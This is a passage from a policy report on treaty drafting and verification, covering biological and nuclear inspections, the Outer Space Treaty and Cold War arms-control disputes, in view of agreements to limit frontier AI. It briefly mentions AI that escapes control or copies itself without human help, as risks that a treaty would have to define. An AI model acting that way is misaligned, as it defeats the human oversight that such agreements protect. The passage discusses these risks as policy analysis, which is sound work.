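Inspection might have helped more. American scientists and officials argued for over a decade about the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths, and no international body had the power to investigate on site. After the Salisbury poisoning, an OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical within weeks. But inspection has limits in biology. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after a defector had described the programme, and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research,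 but their hosts denied everything. Biological weapons are also easier to hide than chemical ones, since a laboratory can destroy a culture and later grow a new stock from a small sample.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, they were still far apart on many points in early 2001, including the scope of the visits. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed.

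Accusations have continued in both directions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States accused Russia and North Korea of violations in a 2025 report, and that Russia has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate those laboratories, but only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France, which each have a veto, voted against it. Russia could also veto an investigation of its own laboratories.

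Open visits may not satisfy an accuser either. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts into a laboratory that Russia had accused of breaking the convention, but Russia kept making the accusation. Inspectors can also miss what a government hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stockpile it declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, officials found 42 aerial bombs that it had never declared. The OPCW confirmed their destruction in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspection seems most useful for giving third countries evidence that comes from neither the accuser nor the accused.

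### Leaving the detail to inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 separates the broad promise from the detail in a different way. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but the treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. Article III obliges these states to accept inspections, known as safeguards, but leaves the terms to agreements they negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's technical documents supply the numbers. For example, its inspectors try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

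This arrangement lets the agency tighten the details without amending the treaty, which would require the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. The agency's board responded in 1992 by asking states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 130 states have since brought protocols based on it into force.

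Each state still has to accept the new terms, and some have refused or changed their minds. Iran accepted the earlier reporting date in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would return to the old rule. The agency replied that Iran could not do this on its own. In 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant under construction near Qom, which the newer rule would have required it to report much sooner.

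North Korea shows how a state can exploit a promise to settle details later. It joined the treaty in December 1985, and Article III gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It did not sign one until January 1992. Within months, inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. The agency's exact methods worked quickly once they applied, but by then North Korea had been running a reactor for years.

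Finke suggests that states accepted such intrusive inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war threatened everyone. But the treaty is weaker evidence of what rivals will accept from each other, because Article III does not require the United States, Russia or China to accept inspections.

### Who can block a revision

Russia could not block the Novichok amendment, because two-thirds of the conference could have outvoted it. In a treaty between two rivals, a two-thirds majority requires both of them, so each can veto any change. They can still revise details by consent, as a US–Soviet commission did for some missile-defence terms. But neither will readily agree to list a weapon in which it has just taken the lead.

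Rivals could give the decision to a larger body, but they would then compete for control of it. Britain has opposed giving Russia a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, arguing in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* that a state that breaches the convention should not help decide how to implement it. Russia wants to return to decisions by consensus, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) insists that fundamental changes need the support of every party.

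If neither side can outvote the other, much depends on what happens when they fail to agree. Finke's proposal for AI, for example, assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, and sets out how they should decide when to raise the cap. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions for raising it, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not, they could agree to extend the cap for two years, or let the agreement end.

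A government that wanted to resume unrestricted development could therefore reject every set of conditions and refuse an extension. If the cap instead stayed in force until the parties agreed to raise it, the most cautious government could veto any increase, and others might withdraw. Finke mentions that letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase could reduce the problem. That could help in a large coalition, but the United States and China would probably each insist on being in the subset.

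A second difficulty is that lists can be slow to amend. The Novichok amendment took nearly 20 months from proposal to entry into force. Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months. An AI list that took 20 months to amend could miss several generations of models. Finke would also require only four months' notice from a state that wants to leave the agreement, so that it can respond quickly if a country outside the agreement catches up.

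A treaty can allow faster changes within a range that the parties approve in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on substances already covered, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding a new substance requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Rivals might accept a similar power to adjust numerical limits, since they would know what kind of change to expect.

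Promises to agree later have a mixed record. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits, which they agreed on in Montreal two years later. The law enforcement exception took decades to reach a vote, and the inspection protocol for the biological weapons convention failed. States that wanted to keep foreigners out of their biological facilities benefited from delay, because the convention had no inspections until everyone agreed on them. Finke would put the limits on AI in place first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. A state that wanted to resume development would then have a reason to negotiate, unless it could simply wait for the agreement to expire.

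A general-purpose criterion would also cover less in AI than it does in chemistry. It would cover a government that built an AI system to attack its rivals. But many people who want limits fear systems that escape the control of well-meaning developers, and a ban on hostile purposes would not apply to those. To cover them, the broad clause would have to describe what a system can do, such as copying itself without human help. Finke considers such limits and finds that nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that a determined developer could not evade.

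## What the words "peaceful purposes" did in outer space

Critics of vague wording say it causes disputes, while its defenders say it only records disputes the parties already had. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a useful test because one of its articles contains both precise and vague wording. The first paragraph bans nuclear weapons in orbit in fairly exact terms. The second reserves the Moon for "peaceful purposes", which the treaty does not define. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted both paragraphs on the same day, and the two governments have argued about weapons in space ever since.

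### Where the phrase stands

The treaty, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" four times. Two uses are in the preamble, which refers to a common interest in using outer space for peaceful purposes. The other two are in the second paragraph of Article IV, which requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". That paragraph forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but it lets soldiers do scientific research and other peaceful work.

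In the first paragraph of Article IV, which does not use the word "peaceful", the parties promise not to put into orbit around the Earth "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

Neither paragraph of Article IV covers a satellite armed with a conventional weapon, because the weapon is not one of mass destruction and an orbit around the Earth is not a celestial body. The preamble covers it, but Grunert (2021), in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?*, points out that a preamble only helps to interpret a treaty's articles and imposes no duty of its own. Article III requires states to obey the UN Charter in space, including its ban on the threat or use of force, but this limits what a state may do with an orbiting weapon more than whether it may have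 one.

The negotiators knew about this gap. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, reports that India thought it "disastrous" to leave conventional weapons out of the ban, and that Mongolia made a similar complaint. The two superpowers left them out anyway, so the treaty has no provision on conventional weapons in orbit, rather than a vague one.

### "Non-military" or "non-aggressive"

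The United States began with the stricter reading of "peaceful". On 10 October 1957, six days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, proposed an international inspection system to ensure that every launch was "for exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes". He said the United States would join without waiting for progress in other arms talks. The Soviet Union, which was ahead in rocketry, refused. In the early 1960s it said it would restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad.

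American officials soon had second thoughts, because they were developing satellites to photograph Soviet territory. According to Grunert, President Eisenhower's 1959 space policy ordered a study to define "peaceful uses of outer space" in the way that would best serve American interests. The policy added that these uses did not necessarily exclude military ones. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore told a UN committee that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". Gore thought space activities should be judged by whether they were consistent with the UN Charter, and that military activities could be.

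The Soviet Union publicly held that "peaceful" meant "non-military". *The Military Ascent into Space* (Maogoto) quotes the space lawyer Ivan Vlasic, who observed that it did so despite its own military uses of space. *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space* (Dore, 1982) cites a 1962 Soviet book on strategy that called for using space for military defence. In the same year, a leading Soviet space lawyer argued that the UN Charter allowed self-defence there. Soviet specialists were thus close to the American reading while Soviet diplomats rejected it.

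The diplomats' main target was the reconnaissance satellite. In April 1963 the Soviet Union proposed declaring that gathering intelligence by satellite was incompatible with humanity's objectives in space, according to The Press' *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963). In the legal arguments described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, the Americans claimed a right to know about preparations for war inside a closed society and called their satellites defensive. The Soviets replied that they would never start a war, so a system for watching them must be meant for an attack. Replacing "peaceful" with "non-aggressive" would not have settled this quarrel, because the two sides disagreed about what was aggressive.

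The Soviet objection faded within months, most likely because the Soviet Union had begun flying its own spy satellites in 1962. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of space principles in December 1963, and Dore notes that it did not ban spy satellites. The meaning of "peaceful" was no clearer than before, but both governments now had satellites they wanted to keep.

### Room for the satellites that checked arms agreements

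Defenders of the vague wording say it left room for the satellites that later verified arms control. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were relying on satellites to count each other's missiles, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. If the Outer Space Treaty had limited all of space to non-military uses, it would have outlawed many of these satellites. Expressly permitting them would have required Moscow to endorse what it had recently called espionage.

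American officials took care to protect the satellites. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* records that even the American proposals on rescuing space crews and paying for accidents were "carefully framed so as not to affect" reconnaissance. In 1967 senators asked whether the Outer Space Treaty would rule out observation from space, and the administration assured them it would not.

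The phrase was only partly responsible, however. American spy satellites had been flying since 1960 without a treaty permitting them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* connects the legal right to orbit them with a different provision, the freedom of all states to use space. The explicit promise in the arms treaties protected them from interference, until it lapsed with New START in February 2026. "Peaceful purposes" helped mainly because it stayed in the preamble. In a binding article about Earth orbit, the phrase would have let Moscow revive its objection whenever relations worsened.

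### Decades of argument about other weapons

The same silence that allowed spy satellites also allowed anti-satellite weapons. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested satellites that could approach a target and explode. In September 1985 an American pilot destroyed a satellite with a missile fired from an F-15, and in 2007 China shot down one of its own weather satellites. When Russia tested anti-satellite weapons in 2020, the United States called the tests "irresponsible". Grunert notes that they were not illegal, because the treaty allows states to develop such weapons and even put them in orbit, unless they are weapons of mass destruction.

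The dispute over missile defence was similar. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The main legal dispute was over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but at the United Nations critics relied on the broader principle of peaceful purposes. In 1988 the General Assembly voted 154 to 1, with the United States opposed, to call for space to be used for peaceful purposes and kept free of an arms race. Critics could use the phrase to win votes, but it didn't give them a rule they could enforce.

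Some lawyers think the phrase does bind states in orbit, under customary law. In Cesari, Blount and Salmeri's *Peaceful Purposes*, P. J. Blount calls it a threshold for the legality of space activities but concedes that its content is contested. He asks what the phrase can forbid elsewhere if the treaty uses "exclusively" only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Wiggins (2024), in *False start*, finds that states have gradually come to treat "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". If so, the custom adds little to the UN Charter, which already prohibits aggression.

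States have tried several times to fill the gap with a new treaty. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on stationing weapons of any kind in space. Russia and China submitted their own draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The revised draft defines a space weapon as an object "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, which China had already tested.

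The draft would also shift the argument from the meaning of "peaceful" to the meaning of "weapon". A satellite with a robotic arm could remove debris or break a rival's antenna, and its owner could say that it was produced only to remove debris. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that an amendment to the treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a majority cannot impose a better text on the others.

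A narrower promise has attracted more support. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its satellites with a missile and scattered debris through low orbit. The following April the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched against satellites from the ground, sea or air. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. The resolution is not binding, and Russia and China voted against it. But it covers an act that other countries can detect by tracking the debris, without having to decide whether the act was peaceful.

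### The bomb that would not complete an orbit

The first serious strain on the treaty involved its more exact paragraph. On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. The LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) records his explanation. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles before falling towards its target. A FOBS would put its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up. A rocket would slow the warhead before it completed an orbit, and it would land about three minutes later. It could pass under some American warning radars, or avoid them by coming from the south.

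The treaty forbids states to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying a nuclear weapon. The Johnson administration's internal papers, collected in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025), show that officials disagreed about whether a warhead was "in orbit" if it came down before completing a circuit.

The State Department told its embassies that the tests had not violated the treaty, because there was no evidence that the vehicles carried nuclear warheads and the treaty did not forbid testing a system that could carry them. The department also argued that even a live warhead would be legal, because it would not complete an orbit. E. C. Welsh, the White House's space adviser, rejected this last argument. Article IV does not mention a "full orbit", he wrote, and a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go round the Earth. A test with a nuclear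 warhead would therefore break the treaty, even if the warhead came down before completing an orbit.

Welsh had the better argument about the wording. An object with that height and speed will keep orbiting unless something slows it, which is why a FOBS needs a braking rocket. McNamara himself had described the weapon as entering "a very low orbit" and dropping "out of orbit". But the department's first argument was enough to clear the Soviet tests, so the administration did not need to settle what "in orbit" meant.

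It also had reasons to avoid a quarrel. McNamara considered the weapon less accurate than an ordinary missile and said that new radars would detect it. The State Department did not want the treaty to stop the United States from building its own FOBS if the country later decided it needed one. The National Security Council staff drafted a statement for a senator, warning that "vague charges" of cheating could provoke countercharges and damage the treaty's reputation around the world. Some members of Congress were much more worried, and Buono reports that one called for McNamara's resignation.

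This episode weakens the claim that precise definitions prevent disputes about compliance, because a clause that looked exact turned out to have a borderline case within weeks. It also shows that a borderline case need not lead to an accusation, since the government best placed to make one preferred the reading that cleared its rival. The Space Review suggests that this reading may partly explain why Washington did not accuse Russia of breaking Article IV when it condemned newer Russian missiles under another treaty.

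The superpowers later addressed the problem in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which expressly banned "fractional orbital missiles". The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union retired the system in the early 1980s without ever putting a warhead in orbit. The law may have had little to do with this. Buono cites a Russian military report from 1991 that attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left the Soviet Union with less need to send missiles by an unusual route.

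### The suspected Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 news reports revealed American intelligence that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. A nuclear explosion in space can damage satellites over a wide area. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion disabled six satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space*.

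The United States and Japan put a resolution to the Security Council that April. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia denied that it was developing such a weapon and argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. Russia and China supported an amendment to that effect, but it failed on a vote of seven to seven.

The argument was about what Russia was doing on the ground, not about the meaning of "peaceful" or even "in orbit". Breaking Defense's *Russia vetos US-Japan resolution against nukes in space* (2024) states that an orbiting nuclear anti-satellite weapon would violate the treaty. SpaceNews reported that, according to American officials, Russia had not yet deployed the device. The resolution asked states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, but the treaty only forbids putting them there.

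Both governments had known about this difference since the 1960s. In 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to orbit nuclear weapons. A later American paper, released by the NRO, the agency in charge of American spy satellites, predicted that Moscow would defend its orbital rockets by saying that the resolution forbade orbiting the weapons but not building them. In 1967 the State Department used much the same argument to clear the Soviet FOBS tests.

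The treaty also gives no state a right to inspect a satellite, an omission that helped make the orbital ban possible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that in September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told the State Department official Raymond Garthoff that Moscow was wary of inspections. Garthoff said the United States would not insist on them. The Soviet foreign minister soon proposed the ban publicly, and the 1963 resolution followed within weeks.

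Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance told the Senate in 1967 that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons, but that so few would not be a significant threat. This made sense for bombs aimed at the Earth, because the Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles. It makes less sense for a weapon aimed at satellites, because one explosion could disable a large share of those in low orbit. The ban's wording is as clear as it was in 1967, but a single undetected violation could now do far more damage.

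### The clearer wording in Antarctica

American and Soviet negotiators had a clearer model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both countries had signed. It also reserves a territory for "peaceful purposes", but its next sentence prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. The treaty still lets military personnel and equipment support research. A country's observers may visit any station at any time, and governments have inspected one another's stations since the 1960s.

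| | Orbit around the Earth | The Moon and other celestial bodies | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful purposes" | in the preamble only | binding | binding |
| Nuclear weapons | banned | banned | banned as a military measure |
| Conventional weapons | not mentioned | tests banned | banned as a military measure |
| Military bases | not mentioned | banned | banned |
| Inspection | none | visits with advance notice, on a reciprocal basis | at any time |

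Governments have quarreled far less over "peaceful purposes" in Antarctica than in space. The Antarctic Treaty's clearer wording probably helped, but so did the continent's low military value. Neither superpower had to give up anything there as important as a spy satellite. President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 to apply the treaty's principles to space, but a ban on all military measures in orbit would have covered the satellites his government was launching. The superpowers copied much of the Antarctic wording for the Moon, where they had no military plans worth protecting, but not for orbit.

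The Antarctic Treaty is imprecise about territorial claims, which it neither confirms nor rejects. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. As with Taiwan's status, nobody has to settle who owns the territory for day-to-day dealings.

### How many of the quarrels turned on the phrase

The phrase is central to a newer dispute over interceptors in orbit. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the development of a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include weapons in space to destroy missiles soon after launch. In May China's foreign ministry said the plan was strongly offensive and violated the treaty's principle of peaceful use. The United States regards such a shield as self-defence. The first paragraph of Article IV does not apply to interceptors that carry no nuclear weapons.

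As with the spy satellites, replacing "peaceful" with "non-aggressive" would not settle whether interceptors are allowed. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile might also be able to hit a satellite, so governments can disagree about whether it is defensive or offensive. Reading "peaceful" as "non-military" would forbid interceptors, but the United States had rejected that reading before it signed the treaty.

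Only two of the seven main disputes, those over the interceptors and the spy satellites, were about what "peaceful" means. The dispute over FOBS was about what "in orbit" means, and the one over the suspected Russian weapon was about the facts and what states may develop. The disputes over anti-satellite weapons and Reagan's missile defence arose mostly because the treaty did not mention conventional weapons, although critics also appealed to the phrase "peaceful purposes". The dispute over the Russian–Chinese draft was about verification and the definition of a weapon. Even the argument about spy satellites began before there was a treaty. The vague wording mostly reflected a disagreement that the two governments already had.

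The treaty's history does not show that vague terms are harmless. The phrase "peaceful purposes" caused little trouble in orbit partly because it imposed no clear duty there. States also had little reason to break the exact ban on nuclear weapons in orbit for most of the time it has been in force, since missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate. One treaty is not enough evidence to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of what its parties wanted to build.

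The words "peaceful purposes" clearly bind states on the Moon's surface, but they have hardly been tested there because no country has yet had a lunar base. The United States and China both plan to land astronauts on the Moon by about 2030. Antonino Salmeri, writing with Cesari and Blount, says everyone agrees the treaty forbids all military activity on the lunar surface. Dore was less certain about satellites orbiting the Moon, since Article IV can be read as covering only activity on the ground. Salmeri also raises the open question of whether a state could make weapons from materials it had mined on the Moon. He thinks this would defeat the treaty's purpose but admits that a literal reading would allow it.

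## What cheating accusations in nuclear arms control were about

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of detailed agreements on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and each repeatedly accused the other of breaking them. These accusations are a better test of the value of precise wording than the Outer Space Treaty, because some of the agreements' clauses contained exact numbers while others left their main term undefined. The two governments sometimes disagreed about what a clause meant, sometimes agreed on the meaning but disagreed about a measurement, and sometimes disagreed about whether one of them had done what the other alleged. Better drafting can prevent only the disagreements about meaning.

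### A "heavy" missile without a definition

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defence and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. American negotiators worried most about the Soviet SS-9, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) large enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. Article II of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) therefore barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement did not define either word.

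The Americans had asked for a definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the day of the signing, the American delegation declared on its own that it would treat any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light ICBM as heavy. The two sides did agree that neither would enlarge the dimensions of its silos by more than 10–15%. Even this limit left room for argument, because a silo that is 15% wider has 32% more volume, and one that is also 15% deeper has 52% more. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the parties had meant to allow the full 15% in only one dimension, or some combination of increases in both.

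The Soviet Union soon began to replace its SS-11, the largest light missile, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study highly critical of Moscow, gives the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's as about 100. That made the new missile some 45% larger, and heavy by the American definition. But Moscow had never accepted that definition, and American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the agreed margin. In a July 1979 report, printed in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the State Department concluded that the SS-19's size was not a violation. The Heritage study reached much the same legal conclusion, but still counted the missile as evidence that Moscow would exploit any gap.

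The SALT II treaty of 1979 finally defined a heavy ICBM by its launch weight and its throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and equipment it can deliver. The treaty set the dividing line at the heaviest light missile either side had deployed, the Soviet SS-19. This let the Soviet Union keep the SS-19 and gave the United States a limit on anything larger.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

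The other 1972 text, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only a few defences against long-range missiles. A country might have evaded the limit by upgrading its defences against aircraft, so Article VI forbade testing other radars and missiles "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define the phrase. A month before the treaty, the United States had said that the phrase would cover a radar that took measurements of a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere, unless the radar was there for range safety or to collect data on the test.

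In 1973 and 1974 American observers saw signs that a radar from the SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down. The Soviet Union might have been measuring its own missile tests, which the treaty allowed, or starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US–Soviet body that the treaty provided for. The Soviet side denied the charge and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for instrumentation. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

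In November 1978 the commission adopted an agreed statement on the wording, which the American commissioner explained in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978). The phrase would not apply to radars that a country built and used only for measuring tests. However, if such radars were phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically, and had a "potential" above three million, they could be located only at ABM test ranges. The potential is the average power in watts multiplied by the area of the antenna in square metres. A missile that merely passed through a radar's field of view did not count as tracked.

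The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* of June 1985 dealt with another doubtful situation. The two sides agreed not to operate air-defence equipment at an ABM test range during a missile test there. If an unidentified aircraft forced one side to do so, that side would explain the event within 30 days.

The rivals agreed on a vague term and defined it later, which makes this an excellent example for advocates of constructive ambiguity. But defining it took six years in one case and thirteen in the other, and the parties never established what the SA-5 radar had been doing. They settled the problem by agreeing to avoid conduct that looked suspicious.

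By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about compliance with the 1972 agreements, and the Soviet Union had raised six. In 1973, for example, Washington asked about new Soviet silos that could have held missiles. Moscow said they were launch-control centres, and American intelligence eventually agreed. Moscow objected that the Americans were deliberately concealing missile silos under shelters of about 2,700 square feet during construction. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but they cut their size by almost half and later stopped using them. In 1976 the Soviet Union missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers and admitted it before the Americans asked.

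Privacy made such concessions easier because a government could change its conduct without appearing to admit a violation. Moscow complained when American publications printed allegations of "violations" before a special session in 1975. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The understanding of June 1985 suggests that the commission could still settle technical questions.

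### The "broad" and "narrow" readings of 1985

The most famous dispute about the ABM Treaty's wording began in Washington. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air or in space, or mobile on land. Until 1985 the American government had read this as covering any technology, including the space lasers of interest to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. On 6 October that year Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts, and restricted only their deployment.

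This "broad" reading relied on two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, a text attached to the treaty, the parties agreed to discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". Supporters of the broad reading argued that Article V covered only the technologies listed in Article II, since otherwise Statement D would be unnecessary. Defenders of the "narrow" reading replied that "currently" showed the list was a set of 1972 examples. They thought Statement D was meant to stop a country from installing lasers at the fixed land sites where the treaty allowed some defences.

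The negotiating record mostly supports the narrow reading. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the ban on mobile systems covered present and future components of any type. That December an American negotiator reminded his counterparts that there could be future systems and proposed the word "currently", which the Soviet delegation accepted. But in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after McFarlane's interview, Nitze called the issue legally "ambiguous". He recalled that the Soviet Union had resisted American attempts to control futuristic systems, and he thought it had accepted as binding only what it had agreed to in writing.

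The treaty's chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, and several NATO allies objected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that same month to follow the narrow reading in practice, but insisted that the broad one was justified. The argument continued in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* describes a 1987 study in which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading. Senator Sam Nunn had concluded that the narrow reading was correct, largely from what the Nixon administration told the Senate before senators approved the treaty. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

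For thirteen years, no one in power found this ambiguity useful. The negotiators had discussed future technologies at length and believed they had dealt with them. The quarrel arose because a later government wanted to build something that the accepted reading forbade. Such a quarrel can arise even when the wording is fairly careful.

The narrow reading also left open what counted as a "component". In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, agreed that this was the real issue. A small laser in orbit might be a laboratory instrument or part of a weapon. They discussed setting a capability threshold for each technology, like the figure of three million that separated powerful radars from smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made a similar proposal in 1987, using mirror size as an example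 because observers could check whether a mirror was more than two metres across.

Negotiators later used this method to separate defences against short-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from defences against long-range ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the agreements would have left interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second unrestricted, as long as nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still have judged for itself whether its faster interceptors complied. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

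### How rock under Nevada made Soviet tests look too big

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Nobody argued about what the limit meant, but the United States had to estimate the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

Seismologists give each explosion a magnitude *m*, based on the size of the waves that reach distant stations through the Earth's interior. It rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

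*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The slope *b* is about 0.75. The constant *a* depends on the site, especially on how well the rock far below it transmits the waves. To estimate a yield, a seismologist reverses the formula:

*Y* = 10<sup>(*m* − *a*)/*b*</sup>

American scientists knew *a* for Nevada because they had measured the yields of many tests there. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the signal. Under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it is colder and absorbs less. Suppose that the same explosion registers 0.3 units higher at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. An analyst who uses the Nevada constant will then multiply the true yield by

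10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup> = 10<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 2.5.

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 377 kilotons, and even a test of 60 kilotons would seem to reach the limit. Because the seismic magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 units changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.36.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. The Senate had still not approved the treaty, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* attributes the delay to arguments over Soviet cheating. Many seismologists thought the government had not corrected enough for the difference between the sites. The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen this problem and arranged for the parties to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests. But the exchange was to take place after ratification, which the dispute over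 yields was delaying.

A second inspection could correct the error in the earlier example of false alarms, but additional distant stations could not correct this one, because every station that relied on the Nevada constant would overestimate the yield in the same way. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site with a method that could correct the error. The visiting scientists placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield, regardless of the rock far below.

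The protocol of June 1990 made the monitoring tried in this experiment a right. For any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to examine the rock. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the explosion by cable at the site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty with these additions, and it took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

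### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a network of inland radars could have helped guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia.

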